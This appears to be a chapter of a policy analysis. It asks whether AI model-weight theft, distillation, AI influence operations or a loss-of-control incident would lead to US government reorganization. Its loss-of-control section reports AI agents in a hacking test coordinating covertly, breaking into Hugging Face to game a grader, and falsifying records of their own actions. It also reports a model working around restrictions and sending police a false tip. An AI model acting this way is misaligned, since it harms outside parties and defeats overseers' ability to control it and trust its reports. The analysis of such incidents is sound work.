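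A company that detects a theft may keep it quiet to protect its reputation. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology. Executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder had no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later.

The law does little to prevent such silence. KQED notes that hacked companies in California must reveal data breaches, but breach laws mostly protect personal data, which doesn't include model weights. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may matter more, because Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. But the Attorney General can delay disclosure for national security reasons, and an intelligence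 agency might well request a delay so it can keep watching the thieves.

Attributing a theft to a foreign state takes more evidence than identifying the thief. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole more than two thousand pages of the company's AI secrets in 2022 and 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that he intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Officials can evidently act on less proof than a court requires, but Beijing can easily cite an acquittal in its defense.

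Of the conditions for a rapid reorganization, a visible consequence is probably the one that a theft of weights is least likely to meet. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers, leaked onto the public internet. The most prominent political response was a letter from two senators. The comparison is imperfect because LLaMA was not the most capable model of its time. But a state that stole a better one would have good reason to use it quietly, for hacking or for its own AI research. If it released a suspiciously similar product, people could attribute the resemblance to distillation. DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which did not require stealing any weights.

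### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Atomic espionage did complete the chain, though in a different order. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and passed a detailed description of it to Soviet intelligence. American codebreakers found evidence against him in Soviet telegrams only in 1949. Using it in court would have revealed that they could read the telegrams, so a British interrogator had to get a confession, which Fuchs gave in January 1950. The codebreaking stayed secret until 1995.

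By the time police arrested Fuchs on 2 February, the public had known about the Soviet atomic test for four months. His spying was a shock because it explained something that already frightened people. In 1951 Congress's atomic energy committee estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The links of the chain therefore depend on one another, because a visible consequence gives investigators a reason to look for a theft and makes the public more willing to believe that one happened.

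The scandal contributed to the creation of one new American body. In September 1950 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and passed the Internal Security Act, which set up a Subversive Activities Control Board to make communist organizations register. This took less than eight months from Fuchs's arrest, faster than the creation of NASA. His confession helped the act pass by leading investigators to the spy ring around Julius Rosenberg that summer, but there were other causes. Congress had been considering similar bills since 1948, Senator Joseph McCarthy had begun his campaign against alleged communists in government, and the Korean War had started in June. The board achieved little and closed in 1973.

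Spying had a clearer effect on secrecy and vetting. In 1952, after the Fuchs case, two further spy scandals and American pressure, Britain began investigating the backgrounds of officials with access to its most sensitive secrets. In the United States, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had already shaped the Atomic Energy Act. The news broke in February 1946, while senators were drafting the act, and they changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The public scandal over Fuchs did not influence the decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which Truman announced two days before Fuchs's arrest.

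### How well laboratories protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is still the standard reference on the subject. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each one (Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*). It also defines five security levels. Level one keeps out amateurs, level three keeps out organized cybercriminals, and level five is meant for a developer that a state has made a priority target. The study found that companies might be unable to stop a determined state without government help (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

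More than two years later, the leading companies have not reached the levels designed to stop states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair criticism of the method. But Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion in an August risk report, where it described state attackers with previously unknown hacking techniques as "out of scope" for its safeguards and added that no frontier developer could stop them.

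The companies are trying to improve their security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for threats among its staff (Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI work. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs at Anthropic under false identities.

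Better security would make companies' work harder, which may explain the slow progress. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, said companies would have to isolate their systems and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that such measures could slow the development of new models. A company that fears losing its lead to China therefore has a reason to delay precautions against Chinese theft. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require companies to do more.

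### The distillation accusations

Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique. Just Security calls it adversarial when the people doing it use fraudulent accounts and evade a company's defences. In February 2026 Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to one Chinese company, MiniMax.

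The White House took up the accusation in April. In a memo, its science director, Michael Kratsios, accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, and the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The memo came shortly before President Trump travelled to Beijing to seek economic concessions (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)), so officials were willing to make the charge at an awkward time.

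On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since 2024. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The usual legal test for blaming a state is control, which is a stronger condition than awareness. CyberScoop reported that the agencies also argued that the scale of the campaigns made distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy. Later that month China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

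It is unclear how much distillation has helped China. Mahmood argues that Chinese models would not stay a steady distance behind American ones if Chinese companies were innovating independently. But published research and a lasting chip shortage could also keep the gap steady.

These accusations have come closer to completing the chain than any known theft of weights. Companies detected and disclosed the campaigns, security agencies named the culprits, and anyone can use the Chinese models that allegedly resulted. The government has responded with warnings, shared information and one instruction in NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI and national security. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect frontier AI, including from distillation. Agencies may help companies vet staff, test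 defences and secure data centres, according to the text the White House published, but companies can decline the help.

Stolen weights would probably cause more alarm than distillation, because a break-in is easier to understand than the misuse of customer accounts. But the response to distillation makes it doubtful that Congress would create a new body just because China had taken something valuable.

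### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of how weight theft might change government is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company called OpenBrain, in February 2027. The company quickly notices the theft and tells the White House, and officials recognize that a state was responsible. They tighten their control over OpenBrain and add military and intelligence personnel to its security team. The president also authorizes cyberattacks on the Chinese laboratory that received the model.

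The theft scenario in AI 2027 depends on several assumptions. Agent-2 speeds up AI research so much that whoever has it can soon build something better. One American company is clearly ahead, and China has gathered enough chips in one place to exploit what it steals. AI 2027 also assumes that the company detects the theft almost at once, which seems optimistic. Its assumption about weak security has held up better. It describes a laboratory still short of RAND's security level three in early 2026, and real laboratories had barely reached that level by December 2026.

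In the story, the White House can supervise OpenBrain more closely after the theft without public anger, because it already has a contract with the company. Officials consider nationalizing the company shortly before the theft but decide against it. They set up a joint oversight committee only months later, after the press learns that a newer model may be out of control. This sequence is plausible, and the American debate over the hydrogen bomb was similarly private, but a scenario cannot show that governments would behave this way.

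### What a theft would probably change

New secrecy rules are the most likely result, because officials can impose many of them under existing powers, as the Commerce Department did with its June directive on two Anthropic models. Past thefts of military technology have also led to new rules more often than to new agencies. In 2009 the press reported that hackers, widely suspected of working for China, had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon introduced cybersecurity rules for contractors in 2013 and began phasing in a certification scheme in November 2025.

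Strict rules could drive talented researchers out of the United States. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China, and regards this as a security risk, but these are also researchers the country could lose. In 1950, during the spy scare that followed Fuchs's arrest, the government took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California. It later let him leave for China, where he led the development of Chinese missiles.

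Closer supervision of laboratories is somewhat less likely, but it would probably follow a theft that the government could prove, even if the proof stayed secret. Officials could use the partnerships under NSPM-11 to begin it, and could justify it with RAND's finding that companies may need government help. Without new legal authority, though, such supervision would not amount to a reorganization.

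A new agency is the least likely outcome. The FBI and the NSA already deal with foreign spies, and a stolen model has no victims voters can picture. The 2015 theft of personnel records led to a reorganization, but those records belonged to the government, and millions of people could see they were affected. A theft of weights might have a comparable effect if somebody later used the stolen model in a deadly attack. Congress would then be responding mainly to the deaths, and the theft would help determine whom to blame.

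## Election interference in 2016 as a precedent for AI influence operations

An influence operation is a covert campaign, usually by a state, to shape opinion or votes in another country. Like a theft of model weights, it works best when nobody notices it. The best-documented case is Russia's campaign during the 2016 American presidential election. It predates today's AI chatbots, but it is still a test of the idea that a reorganization requires a foreign enemy, because American officials firmly and publicly blamed Russia.

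In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), James Lindsay separates influence operations, which target voters, candidates or parties, from election interference, which disrupts the voting or the count. By that definition, most of what Russia did in 2016 was influence, although Americans usually call all of it interference.

### What officials attributed to Russia

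Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, hacked the Democratic National Committee and the email account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. They released the stolen material through the website DCLeaks, WikiLeaks, and an invented hacker called Guccifer 2.0. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization with close links to the government, posed as Americans on social media. The GRU also probed state election systems and copied voter records in Illinois, but investigators found no evidence that it changed any votes.

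The first official finding came on 7 October, a month before the election, when the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DHS and ODNI, 2016) said they were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the hacking. The announcement competed for attention with two other stories that afternoon. The Washington Post published a recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women, and WikiLeaks began releasing Podesta's emails. Interest grew after Trump won. By mid-December, members of Congress and several members of the Electoral College had asked for more information, according to ODNI's *Statement on Requests for Additional Information on Russian Interference* (2016).

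In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the NSA published a joint assessment that President Vladimir Putin had ordered the interference campaign and that Russia had tried to help Trump, though the NSA was less sure of the second point. Special counsel Robert Mueller charged 13 Russians over the social media campaign in February 2018 and 12 GRU officers over the hacking that July. In his report, published in April 2019, he concluded that Russia had interfered "in sweeping and systematic fashion" but did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with Russia.

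Politicians kept arguing about Russia's 2016 operation even though few covert operations have so much public evidence against them. Three days after Mueller charged the GRU officers, Trump stood beside Putin in Helsinki and said he saw no reason why it would have been Russia, a remark he partly retracted the next day. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee disputed the finding that Putin had wanted Trump to win, but a Republican-controlled Senate committee upheld it in 2020. In July 2025 Trump's intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, accused Obama's officials of manufacturing the intelligence assessment of Russian interference. Much of the argument was about Russia's motive and Trump's legitimacy, which mattered more to both parties than who had stolen the emails.

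### What the government built

The table lists the main measures against foreign influence. One was a State Department centre that worked against foreign propaganda, and Congress was already expanding that work in 2016.

| Measure | Origin | What it allowed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center | Executive order, March 2016; wider mandate by statute that December | Tracking and countering foreign propaganda abroad | Mandate lapsed in December 2024; successor office closed in April 2025 |
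| Election systems named critical infrastructure | Decision by the Homeland Security Secretary, January 2017 | Priority for states that asked for federal help, but no power to regulate them | Federal help shrank in 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force | FBI director, autumn 2017 | Investigating covert campaigns and warning technology companies | Disbanded in February 2025 |
| CISA | Statute, November 2018 | Protecting civilian government networks and helping states secure elections | Lost most of its election work and about a third of its staff in 2025 |
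| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Statute, December 2019; opened September 2022 | Combining all agencies' intelligence on foreign influence | Cut back from August 2025 |

Two of these bodies reached the top step of the scale of official reactions after the election, so the events of 2016 did lead to a security reorganization, at least formally. The process was slow, and the intelligence centre opened almost six years after the election. Russian interference was also only part of the reason for creating CISA. The Obama administration had wanted to turn an existing part of the homeland security department into a cyber agency before the election, and a House committee had approved a bill to do so in June 2016.

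In February 2017, the association that represents state election chiefs opposed the designation of election systems as critical infrastructure because its members feared federal control of elections.

### The closures of 2024 and 2025

Republicans came to see some of these bodies as a threat to them. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned social media companies to expect leaks of hacked material. That October, Facebook and Twitter restricted a New York Post story based on files from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The FBI already had the laptop, and much of its content later proved authentic. There is no good evidence that the FBI told the companies to restrict the story, but many Republicans concluded that defences against Russia had helped to silence them. A month later, Trump fired CISA's director, Chris Krebs, who had publicly contradicted his claims of election fraud.

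The Global Engagement Center was the first to close. Congress let its mandate lapse in December 2024, while Biden was still president, after Republicans had accused it of suppressing protected speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio repeated the accusation when he closed its successor four months later. Oremus and Jiménez report a researcher's response that the centre had played a critical role in identifying state-backed campaigns, and that outsiders would now more often have to guess who was behind such campaigns.

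Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. Her aims, according to a memo quoted in the Latin Times, were to free resources and end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". Lawfare reported that the memo also limited criminal cases against unregistered foreign agents to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The first Trump administration had set up the task force (Fortune, 2025). *President Trump’s New Gilded Age* (2025), a February staff report by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, accused the administration of purging experienced officials and disbanding critical task forces.

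CISA put its election security staff on leave the same month and stopped funding a centre through which election officials shared warnings. Kristi Noem, the new Homeland Security Secretary, had told senators that the agency had strayed far from its mission by working on misinformation. The state election chiefs' association, which had opposed the 2017 decision, asked Noem to keep CISA's main services. In August Gabbard announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which she called redundant. She also accused it of helping to justify censorship. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that Congress had created the centre to end redundancy.

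The two sides were partly talking about different work. Officials who flag Americans' posts to a social media company create a real free speech problem. Tracing a fake account to Russian intelligence creates a much smaller one, but the closures ended both kinds of work.

### Did disagreement undo the reforms?

Congress created new bodies in response to the 2016 interference even though the parties disagreed about what had happened and whom those bodies threatened. It passed the CISA law without opposition in November 2018, in the middle of Mueller's investigation. But the disagreement made the new bodies less likely to survive a change of government, which suggests that firm attribution to a foreign state does not produce lasting change when the parties disagree on these points.

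In 2025 the administration also cut many agencies that had nothing to do with Russia, so some of these bodies might have shrunk anyway. But those cuts don't explain why the Global Engagement Center lost its mandate before Trump returned to office, and officials cited censorship and political bias as reasons in nearly every case.

CISA survived because its main job is to protect computer networks, which both parties want, but it lost the work that had brought it into political arguments. An AI agency that tested models for hacking ability would probably be safer from such arguments than one that judged what models tell voters. Legal form gave limited protection. One memo was enough to end the FBI's task force, but a statute did not prevent Gabbard from hollowing out the intelligence centre.

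### How much the campaign of 2016 changed

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts of every account they followed. About 1% of the users accounted for about 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day and 106 from national news media.

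The researchers then compared each person's preferences in April with their vote in November. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in opinions, polarization or votes. But the study is observational, covers only Twitter, and measures what was in people's feeds rather than what they read. It also leaves out the stolen emails, which the press covered heavily and may have mattered more.

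Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. If so, the public reaction to an influence operation can be out of proportion to what the operation achieved, as Kasperson and colleagues would expect of a small accident that people take as a sign of greater danger. But in 2016 Americans mainly reacted by distrusting each other, which made it harder to agree on a remedy.

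### How persuasive AI is

AI could make such campaigns more effective because a chatbot can argue with each voter individually. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI model or a human. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

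AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were also poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a professional fundraiser.

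When researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An operation that reached voters in the last week before an election would lose little of its effect this way, but it would first have to get them to talk with the AI. In the study, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and participants were paid.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a covert campaign. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent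 of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

A foreign government would find it hard to reproduce the stronger result, because it cannot make voters sit through an open argument and rarely controls the chatbots they already use. But ordinary political messages are easy to beat. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

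### AI in real influence operations

Known operations have used AI mostly to produce more material. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that researchers tracking Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, counted 230 items between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 in a later eight-month period, most of them made with AI's help. Monthly output therefore rose nearly fourfold. The campaign impersonated more than 180 people and institutions, according to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*.

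Producing more material has not clearly led to more influence. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found in *Cheap Tricks* that AI-assisted operations often had poor grammar and stiff artificial presenters, and that they reached few real people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, November 2026) reviewed the experiments on persuasion and found no evidence of similar effects outside them. A successful covert campaign might leave little evidence, so this lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

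A suspected influence operation can provoke a drastic reaction, as it did in Romania in 2024. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and owed much of his support to TikTok. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents describing some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. The documents compared the methods to Russia's but contained little proof of Russian control. Two days later the constitutional court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

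The case was sudden and highly visible, but agreement about it soon broke down. Romanian journalists reported that a party in the governing coalition had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu. Vice President JD Vance attacked the annulment in a speech in Munich. Officials barred Georgescu from the new election, which a pro-European candidate won in May 2025. The documents described paid influencers and coordinated accounts but did not establish that AI had made a material difference. The main result was a cancelled vote, an extraordinary use of a court's existing power rather than a reorganization.

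### The American midterms of 2026

Russia used AI against candidates in the elections of 3 November 2026. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes fake videos in which Robert De Niro, Cher and other stars urged people not to vote for Democrats. Some gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes, which suggests the operators had bought the views. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, said a classified report had confirmed Russia's use of AI. The agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems or campaigns.

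The most successful known fake appeared on 20 October, a day after early voting began in Texas. It falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. Jessica Brandt, who ran the Foreign Malign Influence Center during the 2024 election, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that it drew more than 850,000 views in its first day. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it, because no reliable source had yet refuted it. Voters may trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post.

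Voters also saw American fakes alongside foreign ones. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 elections, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. A voter who has seen dozens of domestic fakes is less likely to find a Russian one shocking.

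The parties did not even agree on which country to worry about. In July Trump warned in a televised address that China had tried to influence the 2020 election, but Lindsay notes that the actions he cited involved legally acquiring voter rolls. Democrats were instead planning how to react if Trump alleged foreign interference in the midterms, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026). Meanwhile, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites officials and others who said federal cooperation with states and technology companies was weakening.

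### Whether an AI operation could reorganize anything

An influence operation can become a sudden event if somebody exposes it on a single day or if an election produces a result that nobody expected. But exposure usually comes after the operation has had most of its effect, and nobody can show how many votes it changed. Unlike a blackout, which has a start time and a list of victims, an influence operation also leaves people arguing about whether they have been fooled.

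Agreement is the hardest condition to meet, because an operation that favours one candidate gives that candidate's party a reason to play it down. If it succeeds, the people who benefited would have to pass the reforms, and admitting that the operation mattered would cast doubt on their victory. AI worsens this problem by making genuine recordings easier to dismiss as fake.

Republicans and Democrats might agree more easily about an operation that hurt both parties. Meduza reports that American lawmakers think Russia could target pro-Ukraine Republicans as well as Democrats, and Iran hacked Trump's campaign in 2024. The parties would also agree more easily about a fake emergency broadcast that set off a deadly panic, or about tampering with a vote count. Congress would probably treat either as an attack and strengthen the agencies that protect networks and emergency systems.

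An ordinary AI influence operation is therefore one of the events least likely to cause a lasting reorganization. A future president could reopen the bodies that closed in 2025, perhaps quickly, since the plans and many of the former staff are still around. The president after that could close them again unless the other party had come to accept them.

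## A loss-of-control incident

Attacks, thefts and influence operations all have people behind them. In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system takes consequential actions that its developer or operator did not authorize, and there may be nobody who meant any harm. Such events range from trivial to catastrophic, so it helps to separate three grades:

1. Misbehaviour in a test. A model cheats, lies to its evaluators or resists being shut down, but the effects stay inside the laboratory.
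2. Unauthorized action on outside systems. The model reaches computers or people that have nothing to do with its task, and its developer can stop it once somebody notices.
3. Failure to stop. The developer tries to shut the system down and cannot do so promptly, perhaps because copies are running on other people's machines.

Strictly speaking, misbehaviour in a test is only a warning sign, because nothing consequential has happened yet.

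The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, proposed a more detailed scale in February 2026. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning behaviours, including deception, self-preservation and taking resources without permission, and sorts incidents by how frequent and severe these behaviours are. The last column of the table matches IST's levels to the three grades.

| IST level | What it describes | Closest grade |
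|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation | None |
| 1 | Warning behaviour only in research or controlled tests | Misbehaviour in a test |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour | Unauthorized action |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern | Unauthorized action |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more warning behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Unauthorized action, close to failure to stop |
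| 5 | Controls no longer work, and harm is large and hard to contain | Failure to stop |

One of the scale's designers said in IST's February Q&A that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly grades incidents by how hard the harm is to interrupt, as well as by how many people it affects and how badly.

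### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, exercises in breaking into practice software. It left out some of the safeguards its public products have, to see the models' full ability. Some of the exercises were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another.

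OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the incident. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

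The two organizations at first explained the attack differently. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had taken solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they believed an automated grader would reject it because they had not reached it in the approved way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. By late August OpenAI agreed with METR about what the agents were trying to do, and added that the effort had not improved their scores.

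Many agents recognized that attacking a real company was outside their task. A few refused to take part. Another hesitated, then carried on after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

The attack ended in stages. A large share of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network and continued there until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to start shutting the test down. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training of new models. The agents had obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, but OpenAI said they had not affected its own customers' data.

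METR's numbers are probably more reliable than its account of motives. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they analysed it with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the agents' analysis was misleading.

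The break-in was an unauthorized action on outside systems, not a failure to stop. The agents kept going for so long because the people in charge did not understand the agents' activity. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. In early July a security team repaired the service the agents were using and erased the message board without realizing what it was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

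*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) placed the incident at Level 2, but it was published three weeks before METR's findings. METR found that agents had learned to falsify records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it examined contained small-scale falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people, but this still looks like the concealment that IST associates with Level 4. The break-in arguably qualifies as Level 4 if any one of the signs is enough, but not if all of them are required, because it was neither widespread nor irreversible.

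### Other incidents in 2026

Agents other than OpenAI's also left their tests. After the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had gained access to outside organizations' systems, the earliest in April. A configuration error had given Claude internet access that its instructions said it did not have. IST was more worried by a case the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. An agent created fake online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a software project, but the volunteer refused.

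On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to federal agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. One version sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable". Anthropic described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Together, these cases look more like the consistent pattern that IST describes at Level 3 than isolated incidents.

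### The political response

The first organized response came from AI company employees, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, and by the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

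The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing, advocacy groups wanted a federal investigation, and state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. A bill already before Congress, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have the Energy Department evaluate AI systems for risks that include loss of control. No known federal law on the subject had followed the break-in by early December 2026.

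In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios. But on 14 September President Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he hosted AI executives at the White House for the signing of the voluntary accord, which he has called "morally binding".

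On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, two cabinet secretaries and David Sacks among its other members. Sacks had helped to defeat the stricter draft order in May. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

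The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It is also supposed to prevent excessive regulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The 120 days began on 15 October, when the force adopted its charter, and end in February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders did warn companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

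California took the most aggressive step, suing OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Place on the scale of official reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees' letter | None. Private citizens made a request |
| 3 August | House subcommittee leaders ask for a briefing | None |
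| September | Laboratory heads call for a slowdown | None |
| 14 September | Trump's "hoax" remark | None |
| 29 September | Voluntary accord | None. Companies made promises, but no agency gained powers |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Temporary task force |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | None. A state used its existing power to sue |

The task force could still lead to something more permanent. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. If an agency kept that system after the task force ended, and companies had to use it, the agency would gain a lasting security power. But the task force may also leave much of the work to the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let companies set up their own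 organization to write safety and security standards.

### What the break-in caused

The break-in directly caused the letters from the attorneys general, the request for a briefing and California's lawsuit, since all three were about it. Its part in the larger federal measures is harder to establish because Executive Order 14409, the memorandum on military AI and the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model all came before it. Even the clearinghouse for software flaws was announced two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

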